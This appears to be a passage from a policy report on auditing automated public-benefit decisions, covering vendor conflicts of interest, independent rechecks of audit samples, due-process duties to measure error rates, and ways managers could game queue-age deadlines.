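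The vendor should not control the threshold, choose the audit sample or decide which cases count as errors. Its interests may differ from the public's, especially if it earns a share of the spending it prevents, as WISeR's contractors do. A vendor paid for each automatic decision would instead have an incentive to overstate its software's confidence so that fewer cases need a reviewer. The contract should give the agency the full case records and the right to change the threshold without the vendor's consent.

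An outside body should recheck some of the cases the agency audits. In SNAP, states review their samples first, and federal reviewers then re-examine about a third of those cases. This makes it harder for a state to overlook its own mistakes. The OECD found that existing AI oversight bodies mostly issue guidance and few carry out audits, so many countries would need a new or stronger body to do this work.

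Ho and colleagues argue that US agencies may already have a legal duty to test their systems. When courts decide what protections a person is owed, they consider the risk that the government will wrongly take something away. An agency that has never measured its error rate cannot know that risk, so they think introducing AI without an evaluation probably violates due process. They acknowledge that the leading Supreme Court case only implies such a duty. A statute requiring regular audits would be clearer and could require agencies to measure delay as well as wrongful refusals.

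Managers could evade a maximum queue age the way planners can evade a permit deadline, by refusing difficult cases at the last moment or restarting the clock. The agency should therefore measure the wait from the original application until the person gets the money, treatment or permit, and auditors should take extra samples of cases that staff closed just before a deadline. It should also publish every decision to override a trigger, with the reason and the responsible official's name.
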